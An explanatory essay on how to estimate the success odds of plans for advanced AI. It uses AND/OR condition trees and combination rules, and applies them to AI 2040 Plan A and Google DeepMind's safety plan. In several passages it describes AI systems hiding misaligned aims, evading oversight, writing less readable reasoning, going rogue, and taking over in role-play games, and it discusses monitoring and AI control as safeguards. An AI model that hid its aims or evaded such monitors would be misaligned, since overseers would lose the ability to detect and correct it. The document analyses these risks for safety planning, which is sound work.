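# Plans for advanced AI that need several things to go right: how to estimate their odds, and which hold up when parts fail

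## What does it mean for a plan to need several things to go right?

A plan for advanced AI is a proposal for getting from today's systems to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost everything) without a catastrophe. AI companies, research institutes and forecasters have all published such plans. The catastrophes they hope to avoid include people losing control of the systems, war between great powers, and a small group using AI to take power permanently. Many of these plans need a field of science to advance, companies to accept burdens that their competitors may not, and governments to agree, all within the same few years.

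In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. In outline, the plan needs interpretability to mature, AI companies to hold back and rival states to coordinate.

Interpretability is the work of finding out what a model is computing, and why, from its internal activity. Planners want it because a capable model with the wrong aims might hide them until hiding them no longer mattered. Kokotajlo describes this danger in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

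Company restraint means that a developer goes slower than it could, to its own disadvantage, so that safety research has time to catch up. Plans differ in how much slowing they assume. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes the group's advice for a world without an international deal, assumes that the leading company is willing to slow down for several months and that its competitors are between one and twelve months behind.

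Coordination means rival states accept limits on AI development and can check one another's compliance, so none has to race for fear of the others. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Plan A's call for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China. A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Its authors concede that this would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry, but they think racing would be worse.

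### Conditions and the chain rule

A condition is something that must be true or happen for a plan, or one of its steps, to work. Conditions are conjunctive when the plan needs all of them (A and B and C), and disjunctive when it needs only one (A or B or C). Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, describes the usual conjunctive pattern, in which the first step needs condition A, the second needs B, and the third needs C, so the plan fails if any of the three is false.

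The chance that all the conditions hold together is their joint probability. Calculating it requires conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. For example, the chance that China accepts limits on its AI industry may well depend on whether the US has already imposed such limits at home. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now favours regulating American companies first because Beijing is more likely to take talks seriously once Washington has made a sacrifice. That is, he thinks P(Chinese limits given American limits) is higher than P(Chinese limits). Two conditions are independent when learning that one holds doesn't change the chance of the other, so that P(B given A) equals P(B).

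The chain rule puts the pieces together:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Let A stand for interpretability maturing in time, B for companies holding back and C for states coordinating. Assume that each has a 0.7 chance of happening and, for now, that they are independent. These round numbers are for illustration and are not forecasts. Out of a thousand possible futures, interpretability matures in 700. Companies also hold back in 70% of those, which leaves 490, and states coordinate in 70% of the 490, which leaves 343. The joint probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Although each condition is more likely than not to hold, the plan is nearly twice as likely to fail as to succeed.

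The order of the conditions does not change the result, but it determines which probabilities the estimator needs. The second factor is the chance of restraint in futures where interpretability has matured, and the third is the chance of coordination in futures where both of those conditions have been met. Someone who estimates each condition separately by gut feeling has implicitly assumed that the three are independent. Real conditions seldom are, since a single frightening accident could move companies and governments together.

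Public administration scholars used this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examines Pressman and Wildavsky's well-known model of how government programmes get carried out. Under that model, the odds of approval are so low that the success of any federal programme looks like a paradox. Bowen later relaxed the assumption of independence. Federal programmes do sometimes succeed, which is a reason to be careful about calling a plan hopeless just because multiplying the odds of its steps gives a small number.

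### AND points and OR points

A tree is a convenient way to set out a plan that mixes the two kinds of condition. The plan's success goes at the top, with the things it needs below. Every branch under an AND point must hold, while only one branch under an OR point has to.

The three-part plan as it stands has a single AND point with three branches. But interpretability is a means to an end, and there may be another way to reach it. Google's safety plan of April 2025, in a passage that Dickens quotes, has two lines of defence: measures to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goals, and behind them a set of measures, often called AI control, to limit the harm if it pursues them anyway. Borrowing that idea, the tree becomes:

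- The plan succeeds if all of these hold (AND):
  - Developers can keep their models from doing serious harm, because at least one of these holds (OR):
    - interpretability matures in time: 0.7
    - AI control works on models that nobody fully understands: 0.5
  - Companies hold back: 0.7
  - States coordinate: 0.7

An OR point fails only when everything under it fails. If the two technical routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so the OR point has a 0.85 chance of holding. The whole plan's chance of success is then 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.42. It was 0.34 before adding the backup, which has only a 0.5 chance of working.

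Even if technical backups made the OR point certain to hold, the plan's chance of success would be only 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, because it would still need both companies and states to do their part. The same backup, with a 0.5 chance of working, would help far more if it could replace the whole plan, whatever had gone wrong. The chance of success would then be 1 − (0.66 × 0.5), or about 0.67. But a measure that works even when the science, the companies and the governments have all failed is much harder to find than a second technical safeguard.

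Dickens says that breadth matters most at the root of the tree. He wants planners to choose a set of actions where the first works if condition A holds, the second works without A if B holds, and the third works without either if C holds. With the same three chances of 0.7, this disjunctive plan fails only if all three conditions fail, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of the time. It therefore succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 34% for the conjunctive plan. The 97% figure is too high for most real plans, because it requires each action to be enough on its own, and few are. Dickens considers Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) the broadest published work, because it covers how things could end well in each of four scenarios.

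### Fragile plans and long shots

Conjunctive fragility is the weakness of a plan that fails if any one of its conditions fails. It is easy to confuse with low probability. A plan that needs only a surprise breakthrough, with a chance of 0.34, is about as likely to succeed as the three-part plan. But the breakthrough plan is easy to recognize as a long shot because its one condition is unlikely, while each condition of the three-part plan is likely on its own. An interpretability researcher, a company executive and a diplomat could each correctly report that their part will probably work out, even though the plan as a whole will probably fail.

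Such a plan would also often fail narrowly. If it needs three independent conditions, each with a 0.7 probability of holding, the most likely outcome, at 44%, is that exactly two hold. The plan as written then fails even though most of the work succeeded.

One way to tell a long shot from a fragile plan is to compare the plan's joint probability with the probability of its least likely condition. In a long shot the two figures are close, and the choice is to improve the odds of that condition or look for a different plan. In a fragile plan the joint probability is well below that of every condition, so improving one condition helps less than its advocates may expect. For example, raising interpretability from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the three-part plan's probability only from 0.34 to 0.39. Adding an OR point, or redesigning the plan to do without one of the conditions, may help more.

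Google's plan, as Dickens reads it, is mainly fragile. He lists eight conditions it needs, such as AI capabilities improving without large unexpected jumps, and calls some likely and others questionable. Even if each had a 0.9 chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all eight would be 0.43. Dickens drafted his post soon after the plan came out in 2025 and is unsure how well it describes the companies' current plans. Plan A looks like both a long shot and a fragile plan. When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo which part was least likely to happen, he named a major deal with China, companies going significantly slower than they could, and full openness about AI research, and said that none of them seemed likely.

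The number of conditions is only a rough guide to a plan's odds. A plan with one condition at a probability of 0.2 is worse than a plan with three at 0.7 each. As Dickens notes, a planner wants a high joint probability, and a short list of conditions is a common way to get one.

### Whether anyone tries it, whether it works, and what happens if it breaks

People who call a plan unrealistic may mean that nobody will try it, that it would not work if somebody did, or that it would leave the world worse off if it failed partway. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a single figure for "the plan's chances" hides which of them is the reason for doubt.

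Plan A is a good example because Kokotajlo has answered all three. 80,000 Hours reports that its authors see a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it happening. Dave Friedman's critical essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) reports estimates of 3–15% from individual authors. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A. Multiplying 5–20% by the remaining 85% gives a 4–17% chance that the world both adopts the plan and escapes total catastrophe under it. That product is low almost entirely because adoption is unlikely, so someone who saw only the product might mistake Plan A for a bad plan.

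The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn at first made this mistake. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he recalls that when he first read the plan, he thought it was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. On reflection, he decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan available.

Kokotajlo's group has also run about ten role-playing exercises in which the organisers told players at the outset that the US and China had informally agreed to attempt something like Plan A. Outcomes were much better on average than in the group's other games, which began in the middle of a race. Because the games assume this agreement, they bear only on the conditional probability that the plan works if the two countries agree to try it, not on the probability that they will agree. About ten games with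 self-selected players are weak evidence even of whether the plan would work.

Friedman argues that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. As an objection about adoption, this is weaker than it sounds, since the authors recommend Plan A while giving it low odds themselves. It has more force against the claim that the plan would work. Friedman points out that inspectors can establish whether a country is breaking the rules, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the deal as the balance of power shifts. The distrust that makes an agreement hard to sign would remain after signing. He reports the authors' own estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

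Whether a plan with those odds is worth trying depends partly on what happens if it fails. BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan* includes among its tests of a plan what happens when parts of it inevitably break. As an invented example, say the world has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe if nobody tries the three-part plan, and a 90% chance if somebody tries it and all three conditions hold. The chance that all three hold is still 0.34. If a failed attempt leaves the world no worse off than before, trying the plan raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to about 64%. If a failed attempt cuts that chance to 30%, trying the plan raises the overall chance only to about 51%.

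Plan A includes a safeguard in case the deal breaks down. Computing power would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so if racing resumed, Kokotajlo expects that the racers could have ten or even a hundred times as much of it as they would have had without the pause. The plan therefore puts new data centres where the rival power can destroy them, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. He thinks a collapse would then leave the world no worse off than if there had never been a deal, and perhaps somewhat better, because the science would have advanced in the meantime. Friedman thinks such exposed sites would invite pre-emptive attack, seizure or destruction in a false alarm.

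Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more hopeful about half-measures. In Mowshowitz's collection he calls Plan A reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, and says that verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. In the role-playing games, it seemed to matter which parts of the plan were implemented. In one game the players restricted computing power but left out the transparency about research. Few people could work with the AI systems, and several years passed with little progress on alignment (making the systems pursue what people intend). Then a new administration took office and lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thought something like this had happened roughly twice.

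## How is a plan broken down into its conditions?

Breaking a plan down means turning an account of what people intend to do into a tree of things that must be true for it to work. The following procedure guards against several common mistakes:

1. State what would count as success, and by when.
2. Go through the plan and write down what each step assumes.
3. For each item, ask whether the plan could succeed if the item were false. If it could not, the item is necessary. If it could, but with worse odds, the item is only helpful.
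4. Where any one of several things would do, join them at an OR point.
5. Order the items so that an estimator can judge each one given those before it.
6. Stop splitting an item once somebody could estimate its odds or check it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) explains in more than a hundred pages how researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. The plan is a good test case because it states many of its assumptions openly. Michael Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls it the best plan he knows of from a leading AI company.

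### What would count as success

Shah and colleagues want to avoid "severe harm", meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity. They concentrate on misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do damage, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They consider systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so they favour safeguards that Google could introduce at short notice. They leave the new dangers of superintelligence to later research.

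Dickens judges the plan as a route to aligned superintelligence, which is a larger goal than theirs, so his list of conditions is different. For example, he asks whether AI short of superintelligence could solve alignment, which matters a great deal for his goal but much less for theirs.

The conditions also depend on whose AI has to be safe. Shah and colleagues concede that one developer's restraint may accomplish little if a careless rival races ahead. If success means that no company's AI causes a catastrophe, the plan needs every leading developer to take similar precautions. Dickens doesn't include this condition among his eight, though he says the plan has many more than he lists. It may well be less likely to be met than any of the eight.

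### The assumptions that the authors state

Shah and colleagues name five core assumptions. They expect developers to keep building AI in broadly the current way, with learning and search driven by growing amounts of computing power and data. They assume that AI will not stop improving at human level, that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and that AI may speed up AI research enough that each advance speeds up the next. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps unless inputs such as computing power and research effort jump too.

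The plan relies on only two of its five assumptions, continuity and the current way of building AI, so multiplying all five probabilities would be a mistake. The other three are precautions, and the plan would be more likely to work if they were false. AI that stopped improving at human level would be easier to supervise, and a long wait for capable AI or research that never accelerated would also help. If each assumption had an independent 0.8 chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.33, but the chance that the two necessary ones were true would be 0.64.

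Even that is too low, because the plan needs only that no new approach replaces the current one. If progress on the current approach stalled, the authors expect that their plan would fail "relatively gracefully", since AI would probably not become dangerous in the ways they describe. If a different approach replaced it, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their plan.

Continuity is harder to do without. The authors admit that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very probably have missed some major problem. Their plan can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. In the research literature, they found few tasks on which a larger model had gone straight from chance to above 90% accuracy, and their two examples each involved roughly ten times as much training computation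 or more. This is fairly good evidence that making models bigger rarely causes such jumps, but weaker evidence about new training methods, which the authors think could cause one, though they consider that unlikely.

The evidence also covers only what models can do, not what they are inclined to do. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety but was speaking for himself and not for Google, told 80,000 Hours that a model's inclination to do harm could change considerably from one version to the next, because it depends on details of the last stages of training.

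Interpretability, which the three-part plan cannot do without, is only helpful here. Shah and colleagues hope that it will strengthen their other safeguards, but consider it too immature for the uses they have in mind. A helpful item belongs inside the estimate for whatever it helps. Suppose that interpretability has a 0.5 chance of maturing, and that monitoring works with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.6 if it does not. Then:

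P(monitoring works) = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

Someone who listed interpretability as necessary would get 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

### Dickens's eight conditions

Dickens starts from what Google proposes to do and asks what would have to be true for it to work. Google means to work out how to handle stronger systems as it comes to understand them, which requires:

- capabilities that improve at a fairly predictable pace, with no unexpectedly large jumps
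- enough time to find safeguards once new abilities appear

It means to apply stricter measures when models become capable enough, which requires:

- somebody who can tell accurately what level of capability is dangerous
- tests that bring out dangerous abilities where they exist

And it means to use AI to help align later AI, which both Dickens and the plan's authors call bootstrapping. This requires:

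- a helper AI that is aligned, or whose misalignment is easy to spot, or that people can use safely without aligning it
- a Google that spends enough computing power on alignment research when it could do something more profitable
- a helper AI that can solve alignment without itself threatening humanity's existence
- an alignment problem that AI short of superintelligence can solve

### Would one failure sink the plan?

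Dickens says that if any one of the eight fails, the whole plan fails. This is too strong, because several of them have fallbacks.

If Google ran short of time, it could gain more by slowing down or by having AI do more of the safety research. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team tries to foresee the problems of the coming months and prepare for them, and that if it is not prepared, the response is "possibly slowing down". Slowing down is not certain because his team only advises, and Google's chief executive can overrule it. Having AI do more of the safety research would take computing power that Google could use for something else.

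Google also doesn't have to identify the dangerous level of capability accurately, as long as it doesn't set the warning threshold too high. Shah describes a safety buffer, in which tests give a warning well before a model reaches the level Google considers dangerous. Setting the threshold too low causes unnecessary work and delay.

Tests that miss an ability are a more serious problem, since users may discover it after release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its most advanced models, allows staff to assess AI's contribution to AI research by looking at how much their own work has sped up. Detecting an ability from its effects may be soon enough if it builds up gradually, but it is too late for an ability whose first serious use is a catastrophe, such as helping to build a biological weapon.

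The condition on the helper AI is already an OR point, and Dickens wants more of them. But Shah and colleagues give a reason to think that some of its alternatives may not work. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but they would not make it try its best at research, and people may struggle to notice sabotage in work that nobody has done before. For bootstrapping, Shah and colleagues count only on training an aligned model. Suppose the three alternatives have independent chances of 0.5 for alignment, 0.4 for easy detection and 0.3 for safe use without alignment. The OR point then has a 0.79 chance of holding, but only a 0.5 chance if alignment alone gets the research done.

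Detection may also be getting harder. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read, and Shah guessed, not long after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, that monitoring this reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years. In September 2026 he and his colleague Anca Dragan warned that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become less transparent, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. They added that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable. If opaque reasoning gives OpenAI an advantage, Google will find it harder to keep its own models' reasoning readable.

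Dickens's requirement that the helper AI pose no existential threat largely repeats the condition on alignment and supervision. A reliably aligned AI would pose little threat of its own, however capable it was, and Google might still contain a misaligned one. Multiplying by a separate probability for this requirement would count much of the same danger twice.

Shah and colleagues imagine AI short of superintelligence solving alignment through a succession of systems, each aligning the next, so no single system would have to solve the whole problem. Dickens worries that people may need moral advances before they can specify how AI should behave, and that unaligned AI could not make those advances for them. If he is right, the route to superintelligence is blocked, but Google could still meet its present goal.

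No technical work can replace Google's willingness to bear costs. Shah thinks AI that speeds up capabilities research could speed up alignment research just as well, as long as the company is willing to spend the computing power. He doubts that promises can guarantee this, since companies can abandon them, and would prefer outside auditors with real access. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the company's framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

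The plan would probably fail if continuity broke down by more than the safety buffer can absorb, or if Google were unwilling to pay for safety. Most of the other conditions have at least a partial fallback. Dickens's claim is too strong logically, but his worry is partly justified because several of the fallbacks also depend on Google's willingness to pay.

### From a list to a tree

The results fit into a tree for misalignment, using the authors' own goal. One branch relies on Google DeepMind's (2025) statement that it applies some safeguards as a standard part of developing a model, before any alarm goes off. Each of Dickens's conditions keeps its earlier probability of 0.9, and each added fallback gets 0.5. These probabilities are invented, and the conditions and fallbacks are treated as independent for now.

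- The plan succeeds if all of these hold (AND):
  - No jump in capability outruns the safety buffer: 0.9
  - Strict safeguards are in place when a model becomes dangerous, because at least one of these holds (OR):
    - the alarm is low enough (0.9) and the tests find the dangerous abilities (0.9)
    - the standard safeguards are already strict enough: 0.5
  - Safety work keeps up, because at least one of these holds (OR):
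    - there is enough time anyway: 0.9
    - Google slows down: 0.5
  - The model is aligned, or people can catch or contain it if it is not: 0.9

The branch on strict safeguards has a 1 − (0.19 × 0.5), or about 0.91, chance of success, and the branch on safety work has a 0.95 chance. The whole plan comes to about 0.70. Reaching aligned superintelligence would also require Google to pay for alignment research and the problem to be solvable by lesser AI. If each of these has a 0.9 chance, the total falls to 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the flat list of eight conditions.

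Continuity comes first in the tree because a safety buffer does little good if capabilities can jump past it. Whether Google slows down comes after whether there is enough time, because a slowdown matters only in futures where time has run short. In many of those futures, competition will be fierce or AI research will be accelerating, and Google will lose the most by slowing down. Someone who put the probability of a slowdown at 0.5 in general might therefore put it at 0.2 in those futures. With a 0.9 chance of having enough time anyway, that change lowers the plan's overall probability of success only from 0.70 to 0.67. If the chance of having enough time were 0.5, it would lower it from 0.55 to 0.44.

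Some items, such as "Google will pay for safety", are still too vague to estimate. That one is easier to judge when split into two questions, whether outsiders can see how much computing power safety research gets and whether anyone outside the company can stop a launch. "Misalignment is easy to spot" depends partly on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and Shah told 80,000 Hours that a forthcoming paper would show how to calculate a limit on this from a model's design. Shah and colleagues also propose stress tests, in which a team tries to prove one of the plan's assumptions false. Once an item is specific enough to test this way, splitting it further mostly adds guesses and can bias the total.

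### Why counting conditions is not enough

Four independent conditions at 0.81 each give the same overall probability, 0.43, as the flat list of eight at 0.9 each, because 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9. Joining the items on Dickens's list in pairs with "and" would halve its length without making the plan any safer.

Dickens suggests looking for the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions, though he concedes in a footnote that the joint probability is what matters. His rule is fair if the conditions are about equally likely, but not if one of them is very hard to meet. He judges that Off Switch and Halt, the strategy Barnett and Scher prefer, has the fewest conditions. But getting governments to agree to a halt might be harder than meeting several of Google's conditions combined.

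### What Google has changed since

Google has added to the 2025 plan without replacing it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists two versions newer than the plan, from September 2025 and April 2026. In the latest, Google DeepMind still refers readers to the 2025 paper for its safeguards against misuse and misalignment.

The April 2026 version adds "tracked capability levels", which are set lower than the existing thresholds to catch significant but less severe risks. One covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. The company may also test more often if progress is reducing its safety buffer. Both changes make it less important to judge the dangerous level exactly. In June 2026 DeepMind published a plan that assumes some of its AI agents will go rogue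 and relies on monitoring and access control (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*). This strengthens the fallback for misaligned models.

The conditions about time and willingness have changed less. Google DeepMind says it may wait to choose specific safeguards until a model reaches the relevant level, so it still needs enough time at that point. Its staff must judge the safeguards adequate before they release a model or put it to high-risk use inside the company, but not before they develop it further. For misuse, they may also consider whether a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since releasing Google's model would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but it makes Google's caution depend partly on that of its rivals.

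### Depth-first and breadth-first plans

Dickens calls a plan depth-first if it follows one chain of steps towards the goal, and he gives Google's plan as an example. He calls a set of actions breadth-first if they rest on different conditions. The terms come from computer science, where a depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, and a breadth-first search looks a short way along every path first. Dickens wants both kinds of plan, with breadth within each part as well as at the top level. He credits Google's two lines of defence as a small example of breadth within a part.

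Shah describes a more flexible approach than a single chain of conditions. Quoted in the online discussion *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he says his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and that it does not aim to know how to align superintelligence "or else do nothing". A team that keeps revising its plan can survive a wrong forecast, but only if it has time to revise and another plan to switch to. Shah and colleagues say they would have to think again if a new way of building AI became dominant, but they do not say what they would do instead.

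One reader who replied to Dickens doubted that a breadth-first plan could exist. The reader argued that if AI can become wildly superhuman within hours of training and without warning, nobody can do anything about it, and that otherwise people must build a series of AIs in which each aligns the next. The reader overlooked the option of not building stronger AI, but the argument does show that technical plans that look different may share a condition.

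Another reader suggested adding many stories about well-behaved AI to the text that models learn from. This probably wouldn't achieve much, as the reader admitted, but it would be cheap and wouldn't interfere with anything else. If it had a 0.05 chance of being enough when everything else had failed, it would raise a plan's chance of success from 0.70 to about 0.72.

Dickens wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and wants governments to require plans for a range of scenarios, including different speeds of AI progress. Under such a rule, Google would have to write a plan for a sudden leap in capability, the scenario its current plan leaves it least prepared for.

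## Can success in one area make up for failure in another?

The estimates so far treat every condition as either met or not met, but most conditions can be partly met. Interpretability tools might expose some hidden aims and miss others, and a treaty might cover the largest data centres but not the smaller ones. How easily a plan fails then depends on how its partial successes combine.

Suppose company restraint and international coordination each score 0.9 on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success), while the technical work scores 0.2. The plan is nearly certain to fail under one plausible rule for combining these scores, but in excellent shape under another.

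### Four rules

The product rule multiplies the scores, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.16. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used it to describe work in which one botched task can ruin the whole product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because the launch temperature made one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer scores a worker by the average share of the product's full value that survives the worker's task. A score of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of losing all the value or a certain loss of 5% of it, so the rule covers partial success as well as pass-or-fail conditions. In Kremer's model, adding more workers doesn't make up for lower quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

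Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied how the separate efforts of a community's members combine into something they all share. Under the weakest-link rule, the result is the lowest score, here 0.2. This rule tends to apply where each contributor has a veto over the result, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the result is the highest score, here 0.9. This tends to apply where there is a single, overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win.

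The last rule adds the scores and counts the plan a success if the total reaches some threshold. Here the total is 2.0, so the plan succeeds if the threshold is 1.8 and fails if it is 2.2. Varian illustrates three of the rules with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only that point matters. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

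Real cases often lie between these rules. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats weakest link and best shot as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker link" and "better shot" situations. One formula covers such a range:

M = ((x^p + y^p + z^p) / 3)^(1/p)

Here x, y and z are the scores, and p measures how well one area can replace another. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average, 0.67 in the example. When p is −1, the weak area counts for more and M falls to 0.42. As p falls without limit, M approaches the lowest score, and as p rises without limit, it approaches the highest.

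### Lintz's three pillars

In 2022 Alex Lintz proposed a model of AI safety that works roughly like a threshold on a total. It assumes that deploying unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. Avoiding that takes enough success on some combination of three pillars:

| Pillar | Strong success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Someone solves the problem before anyone can deploy AGI, and everyone can use the solution | A solution arrives months or years after the first developer could deploy, and its makers can tell whether it works | At the current pace, a solution might take decades longer |
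| Deployment decisions | Everyone able to deploy AGI understands the danger and always refrains when it is unsafe | Developers are fairly good at telling real solutions from false ones | At least one developer would deploy an unsafe system |
| Coordination | Nearly all countries agree on the danger and control access to computing power | Cooperation between labs, or one lab's strong lead, keeps the pressure to deploy low | Developers face strong pressure to deploy unsafe systems |

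Lintz suggests setting the threshold at 100 points. A plan could reach it with about 33 from each pillar, or with 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. So strong success on one pillar nearly removes the need for the other two, while outright failure on one requires strong success elsewhere. Partial success on all three may or may not be enough. In one of Lintz's invented scenarios, a few cooperative labs lead the field, and a year after they could first have deployed AGI, OpenAI finds a solution that outsiders can verify. In another, two years pass without a solution, and China copies a leading lab's model and deploys it unaligned.

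If the scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 count as 90, 90 and 20 points, they total 200, twice Lintz's bar. The product rule gives the same plan 0.16. Lintz also thinks each pillar needs some minimum, since developers would still have to adopt even a cheap and easy solution. This partly reconciles the two results, because a technical score of 0.2 might be below that minimum.

Two more scenarios suggest how far restraint can make up for weak science. In one, the United States and China both refuse to deploy AGI for fifty years, until emulated human minds work out how to align it. In the other, the US government shuts down every competing project and waits, but after a decade of delay and public pressure, the head of the lab deploys a system that nobody can properly check. Restraint makes up for slow research only if it lasts until the research is finished, and the scenarios are not evidence of how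 long it would last.

The pillars also differ in how individual developers' efforts combine. Technical alignment is close to a best-shot problem, because one group's solution could serve everybody if it were easy to share. Deployment is a weakest-link problem, because one reckless developer is enough to cause failure. Adding developers can therefore help with alignment but make deployment less safe. Varian finds a similar pattern among contributors whose costs differ, where adding contributors raises reliability if it depends on their total effort and lowers it if it depends on the weakest effort.

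Success on one pillar can also raise the score on another. Lintz's example is a foolproof way to read an AGI's mind, worth 60 technical points. It would add perhaps another 60 points for deployment decisions with little extra effort, because developers could see whether a system was aligned. Simply adding the scores misses this gain unless the estimator has already included it in the second score.

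### The bar can move

One commenter on Lintz's model, drawing on the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that people would need the full 100 points as soon as anyone could deploy AGI. The first such systems may be too weak to take over, so people could survive deploying one that was misaligned. They would need more points as AI grew more capable, and the full 100 only by the time somebody built a system that could take over. In the meantime, weaker systems could help with alignment research, or do damage that leaves people less able to respond.

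Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk and works at Anthropic, has a toy model with the same feature. Each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, restraint holds back the frontier, and the developer uses risk evaluation to find out where both are.

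Because of this, restraint can help both by adding to the total and by slowing the bar's rise. Suppose the total is 2.0 and grows by 0.1 a year, while the bar is 1.5 and rises by 0.2 a year. The margin of 0.5 runs out after five years. If restraint halves the bar's rise to 0.1 a year, the margin stays at 0.5 for as long as the restraint lasts. A scorecard that counts restraint only as part of the total leaves out this second benefit.

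### Where more effort helps most

The table shows what an extra 0.1 achieves in the example, depending on where it goes:

| Rule | Result now | Gain from adding 0.1 to the weak area | Gain from adding 0.1 to one strong area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.16 | 0.081 | 0.018 |
| Weakest link | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Best shot | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Threshold on the total | 2.0 | 0.1 closer to the bar | 0.1 closer to the bar |

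Under the product rule, improving one area raises the overall score by the size of the improvement multiplied by all the other scores. Adding 0.1 to the weak area raises the overall score by 0.081 (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), while adding 0.1 to a strong area raises it by 0.018 (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2), so improving the weak area is worth 4.5 times as much. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) applies this reasoning to the long-term future, whose expected value it treats as the product of two factors: the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and how good the future would be if we avoided one. With illustrative values of 80% and 10%, adding a percentage point to the weaker factor is worth eight times as much as adding one to the stronger.

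That comparison is fair only if raising a score by 0.1 takes the same amount of work in every area. If a year's work raised any score by a tenth of its present value, the overall gain would be 0.016 whichever area the work went to. If it instead closed a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, work on the weak area would gain 36 times as much as work on a strong one. Forethought prefers to compare problems in the second way. But an area may be weak because progress there is hard, so a year's work might close much less of the gap there than elsewhere.

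Under the product rule, improving one area also helps more when the other areas are strong. If the two strong areas scored only 0.5 each, adding 0.1 to the technical score would raise the overall score by 0.025 instead of 0.081. Kremer uses this to explain why firms whose other workers are highly skilled bid the most for another skilled worker. For the same reason, an alignment researcher's work achieves more when companies and governments do their parts well.

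Under best shot, only the leading area matters, so improving a weaker one is worthwhile only if it might overtake the leader. In the example, the technical score would have to rise by more than 0.7 to make any difference. Under a threshold, the best points to pursue are the easiest to gain, whichever area they come from. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, a total of 2.0 has a 50% chance of success, and every extra 0.1 adds ten percentage points. If the threshold is certainly 2.5, raising the total from 2.0 to 2.1 achieves nothing on its own.

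Someone who cannot tell which rule applies still has some reason to favour the weak area. If the product, weakest-link and best-shot rules are equally likely, adding 0.1 to the weak area raises the overall result by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.039 for a strong area. That advantage disappears if the same improvement takes just over one and a half times as many resources in the weak area.

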